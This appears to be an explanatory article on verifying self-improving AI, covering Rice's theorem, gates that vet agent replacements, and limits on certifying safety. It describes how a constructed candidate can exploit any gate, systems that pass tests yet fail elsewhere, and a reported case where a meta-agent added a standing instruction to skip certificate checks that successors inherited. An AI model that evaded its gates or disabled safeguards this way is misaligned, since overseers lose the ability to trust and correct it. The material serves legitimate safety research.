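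Demski and Berns have criteria and candidate theorems, but the results are provisional. They worked mostly with the language model Claude Opus 4.8, which also wrote proofs in Lean. At the time of the post, Demski had read neither the Lean proofs nor the formal statements of the theorems. He had repeatedly found large gaps between Claude's claims and what Lean had checked, and he expected to find more. Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't establish whether its model of trust resembles the real world.

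The post lists further limits. The work concerns only outer alignment, the choice of what to train a system to do, and leaves open whether training would produce a system that does it. It also leaves out self-fulfilling predictions, which matter when people act on an AI's advice. Its agents are not updateless and take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Such an agent has a reason to rewrite itself before a predictor examines its code, so people who justifiably trust it today might have no grounds to trust what it becomes.

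## Verification of self-improving systems and its bearing on learned models

A self-improving system needs a test for deciding which changes to adopt. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that acts in the world while it searches for proofs about its own code. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the standard example of a system that requires a proof before each change. The machine's axioms describe its hardware, starting program, environment and utility function. It may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof search, but only after it proves that the rewrite has higher expected utility than continuing with its current code. Continuing includes looking for other rewrites, so the machine must also prove that waiting would not be better.

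Suppose the machine finds a faster planning routine. It switches if it can prove that the new routine always returns the same plans as the old one and that switching saves more time than it takes. A thousand successful trials would not be enough unless its axioms let it use those trials to prove something about the future. If the axioms describe the environment incorrectly, the machine can prove that a harmful rewrite is beneficial. It also runs into the Löbian obstacle if the value of a rewrite depends on what the new code will later prove in the same theory.

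### Rice's theorem

The Gödel machine may never find a proof for a change that would help. A theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 shows that, for most questions about what programs do, no test can always give the right answer.

Let P be a property of what a program computes, so that two programs with the same outputs on every input either both have P or both lack it. If some programs have P and others lack it, then no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has P.

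*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the standard proof, which starts from Alan Turing's result that no program can decide, for every program M and input w, whether M halts on w.

1. Assume that a program that never outputs anything lacks P, and let q be a program that has P.
2. Given M and w, write a program N that first runs M on w. If that run ends, N ignores the result and does whatever q would do with N's own input.
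3. If M halts on w, N computes the same function as q, so it has P.
4. If M does not halt on w, N never outputs anything, so it lacks P.
5. A program that could decide P would therefore decide whether M halts on w, which is impossible.

If a program that never outputs anything has P, the proof uses a q that lacks P and proceeds in the same way. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines, which are easy to check.

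### A gate that always gives an answer

Moser and colleagues study a gate, a program that compares the current agent with a proposed replacement and always halts with "accept" or "reject". A test suite, a reward model and an automated code reviewer can all serve as gates. Moser and colleagues ask whether any gate could accept every improvement and nothing else.

Their first theorem uses a simple measure of quality. An agent scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. Let the current agent output 0, and let V be any gate. By quining, one can write a replacement q that contains both V's code and q's own code. On input 0, q runs V on the proposal to replace the current agent with q, then outputs 0 if V accepts and 1 if V rejects.

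If V accepts q, then q scores 0, so V has accepted a change that is not an improvement. If V rejects q, then q scores 1, so V has rejected an improvement. The same construction works for any measure that depends only on what an agent computes and that ranks some agent above another.

Rice's theorem already implies that no gate is perfect, as Moser and colleagues acknowledge, but their proof adds an explicit candidate that exploits the gate. The proof also extends to an easier task, in which the gate only has to pick one improvement from a list of proposals. In this case, the program that generates the list proposes one new agent, followed by endless copies of the current one. The new agent scores 0 if the gate picks it and 1 otherwise. The gate therefore either picks something that is not an improvement or misses the only improvement on the list, even if it can read the generator's code.

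A reflective oracle avoids a similar problem by answering at random, but randomness does not help a gate that must be right with probability at least 2/3 on every proposal. Since the gate always halts, an ordinary program can go through all the gate's possible coin tosses, compute the exact probability that the gate accepts, and accept when this is at least one half. That program would be a perfect deterministic gate, which the first theorem rules out. Hiding the gate's code makes a bad candidate harder to find, but one still exists, and anyone who can submit proposals and see the verdicts may learn to predict them. The theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a person.

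A perfect gate becomes possible if it only has to evaluate what agents do within a fixed time. Suppose an agent scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps, and the gate receives a limited number of proposals. The gate can then run each proposal for T steps and pick any that scores higher than the current agent. The program q no longer rules out a perfect gate, because q would have to run the whole gate, which takes more than T steps, so it scores 0.

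But this gate can still make the system worse by accepting a series of changes. Moser and colleagues give a construction that, for six tasks, produces these agents:

| Changes accepted | Solved within the time limit | Solved, but too slowly | Not solved | Score the gate sees | Tasks solved in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
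| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each change makes the agent faster on one task and unable to solve another. The gate accepts all three changes, and the final agent solves half as many tasks as the first. None of the agents tries to deceive the gate. A longer time limit would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with one.

### Whether safety survives the next update

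Gumbau Mezquita asks whether a safety property will persist when a system modifies itself. He represents self-modification as a computable rule Φ that turns the code of each version into the code of the next, and he requires that versions computing the same function have successors that compute the same function. He proves that no program can decide, for every version, whether that version and its successor are both safe or both unsafe, as opposed to one of each. The theorem assumes that Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe, that a program that never outputs anything is unsafe, and that Φ leaves such a program unsafe.

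The proof applies Rice's theorem again, because whether a version keeps its status depends only on what it computes, and the assumptions guarantee that some programs keep it and others do not.

From this he concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a system known to be safe will still be safe after its next update. The conclusion does not follow, as his own example shows. There, a program is safe if it gives an output on every input, and the update removes its outputs on all inputs except 0. The update makes every safe program unsafe, so anyone who knows that a program is safe also knows that it will be unsafe after the update. The theorem holds in this case only because no program can decide which programs are safe to begin with.

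The conclusion is true for some other updates. Suppose a program is safe if it outputs 1 on input 0, and the update makes it respond to input 0 as it previously responded to input 1. A safe program stays safe if and only if it output 1 on input 1 before the update. No program can decide this in general, even for programs known to be safe before the update.

Gumbau Mezquita answers the objection that real computers are finite with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. It implies that no program can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether the sentence is true in all finite structures. The proof describes a machine's run in a sentence that is true in some finite structure exactly if the machine halts. Exhaustive search can settle a property for one finite configuration of hardware, although it may take far too long, but no algorithm can settle every such property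 for all finite configurations at once. This obstacle is weaker than it may seem, because a designer usually needs a guarantee only for particular hardware.

He also argues that a second AI cannot provide the missing guarantee, because it would have to be as general as the first and would need a supervisor of its own. His theorem assumes that every supervisor also rewrites itself in ways that can make it unsafe. But a fixed proof checker does not rewrite itself, and it can check proofs it could never have found.

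### Certifying one system

All these theorems concern a single procedure that must give the right answer for every program. They do not show that any particular system is impossible to certify. For example, a program that doubles any whole number it receives outputs only even numbers, and a one-line proof covers all its infinitely many inputs.

Gumbau Mezquita overlooks such proofs when he argues that any checker that finishes in finite time can inspect only a limited part of a system's behaviour. His theorem covers only checkers that test a system's outputs on a finite set of inputs. For any such checker that accepts every system that passes its tests, he constructs a sequence of systems that each behave correctly on the current test inputs and wrongly on all others. A checker that reads the code can avoid being fooled in this way, because the code may show that the system treats a list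 of inputs specially.

Designers can also build a self-modifying system so that it is easy to certify. Suppose every version sends its commands through a filter that blocks the command to open a valve, and updates can rewrite everything except the filter. By induction, every version keeps the filter and so cannot open the valve, even if the rest of the system keeps changing forever. This is a counterexample to Gumbau Mezquita's claim that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

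He accepts that his theorem may not apply to a system whose updates are restricted, but says that such a system loses some capacity for self-improvement. By his definition it is then no longer fully general, so the conflict he describes between safety and generality is partly a matter of definition. In practice, the filter works only for harms that someone can recognise in a single command.

Some individual systems cannot be proved safe in a given theory. Consider a program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic (PA) and opens the valve if it finds one. If PA is consistent, the program never opens the valve, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem PA cannot prove this. A stronger theory can, and designers have no reason to build a controller whose safety depends on such a question.

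Another way around the theorems is to let the gate reject some good changes. The theorems rule out only a gate that never accepts a bad change and never rejects a good one. Either guarantee is possible alone, since a gate can simply reject everything or accept everything. The Gödel machine lacks the second guarantee, but if its axioms are true, it accepts only real improvements.

Moser and colleagues show that any gate of this kind misses infinitely many improvements under their simple measure of quality. No program can list exactly the real improvements, because this would sometimes require confirming that the current agent runs forever on input 0. A program can list all the changes that have a proof, so if the gate missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to that list would give exactly the real improvements. The argument does not show whether the missed improvements are only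 contrived programs like q or include the most useful changes available.

### The capacity to keep learning

*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) derives a different limit, caused by a shortage of data. The agent in the paper learns to classify examples and can change the set of rules it chooses from. It adopts a change when it can prove that the change immediately raises its utility, like a Gödel machine that looks only one step ahead.

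VC dimension measures the capacity of a set of rules. It is the size of the largest group of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes if x is at least k" have VC dimension 1. They can label 5 either yes or no, but none of them labels 3 yes and 5 no. If a set has VC dimension K, roughly K/ε² examples are enough for a learner to come within ε of the best rule's error rate, however the examples are distributed. If the VC dimension is infinite, no fixed number of examples is enough for every distribution.

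Wang and colleagues prove that this guarantee survives self-modification if and only if the union of all the rule sets the agent could reach has finite VC dimension. An early version of the paper limited only the VC dimension of each set, which is not enough. A set with a single rule has VC dimension 0, but an agent that can move between infinitely many such sets may be able to produce any labelling.

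An agent can stay within the limit by applying two checks to every change. The new rules must belong to a fixed family with VC dimension at most K, and the error rate on a separate validation set must fall by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the largest possible gap between validation error and true error for any rule in the family, and τ is a safety margin. Suppose ε is 0.02, τ is 0.01, and the validation error falls from 0.30 to 0.25. The true error was at least 0.28 before the change and is at most 0.27 after it, a drop of at least 0.01.

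The checks protect the agent only while they stay in place. Wang and colleagues require that the agent cannot change the checks, or can do so only in ways that preserve the limit on capacity. They do not show that the agent would want to keep the checks, which is a question about reflective stability.

The early version also reported experiments. An agent whose capacity grew without limit ended with a test loss of 0.409, compared with 0.350 for an agent with a cap. Wang and colleagues called this a 17% improvement, dividing the difference by the lower loss. Relative to the uncapped agent's loss, the improvement is 14%. Ordinary overfitting could produce such a difference, so the result illustrates the theorem but does not test it. A later version of the paper omits the experiments.

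The guarantee also has little bearing on large neural networks. For a common type of network with W adjustable weights, an upper bound on the VC dimension grows roughly as W log W. With a million weights, this is about 14 million, and reaching an ε of 0.02 would take about 35 billion examples, ignoring constants. Wang and colleagues accept that modern networks often learn far better than such worst-case bounds predict, so an agent that loses the guarantee may still learn well. Their proof that self-modification can destroy the guarantee assumes an agent whose utility function rewards greater capacity for its own sake.

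*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the capacity condition to methods that correct an AI system, such as training on human feedback. People can give only a finite number of corrections, and the system has to generalise from them. The paper argues that if the system can expand its own capacity without limit, the corrections may no longer carry over to new cases. This is a reason to keep a system from controlling its own learning process. However, the corrections may still generalise, since the theorem shows only that nobody can guarantee this in advance.

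### Whether the results apply to neural networks

Löb's theorem applies to reasoners whose beliefs obey the derivability conditions, and a language model need not obey them. It assigns probabilities to text, it can assert a sentence in one conversation and deny it in another without going on to assert every other sentence, and it acts without requiring a proof. The theorem therefore does not imply that such a model would refuse to trust a copy of itself.

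In January 2024, MIRI, where much of the research on successors began, announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over its research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. That judgement was about the time remaining and does not settle whether the theorems apply to learned systems.

The results about gates require much less than Löb's theorem. They treat an agent as a program, and a trained network together with the code that runs it is a program. A network that reads a limited amount of text and then stops has only finitely many possible inputs, so exhaustive testing could in principle settle any question about its outputs. This is impossible in practice because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ different inputs of 1,000 tokens. Undecidability becomes relevant when the network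 can also write and run programs with no limit on time or memory.

Engineers usually judge neural networks by testing them, because they can rarely prove anything useful about millions of weights. Gumbau Mezquita's systems that behave well only on the test inputs are therefore more relevant to trained models than his theorem about updates. His construction shows that a system can pass the tests and fail on every other input, but it gives no reason to expect training to produce such a system.

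The logical limits can also apply to the people who check a network, regardless of how the network reasons. Suppose engineers require a proof that each new version of a system is safe, and the system proposes a new proof checker for the same theory. By Löb's theorem, the engineers cannot prove in that theory that everything the new checker accepts is true. They may still be able to prove that it accepts exactly the same proofs as the old checker, which is enough if they already rely on the old one.

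*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that some AI systems already revise the procedure that improves them. In one system, Hyperagents, a "meta-agent" can change both the agent that carries out tasks and its own method of making changes. Franziska Roesner and Tadayoshi Kohno tested Hyperagents on tasks involving self-signed certificates, which websites issue to themselves and software normally refuses to trust. The meta-agent added a lasting instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean set of tasks.

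A simple test for certificate checks could have caught this failure, so undecidability did not cause it. But the experiment shows that a learned system can pass an unsafe feature on to its successors without reasoning about proofs. Pu and colleagues also cite work in which the scores used to accept updates rose while an outside measure of correctness fell, much as in the six-task example. They conclude that whenever a system changes its improvement procedure, people need to reassess the tests and safeguards that will govern later updates.
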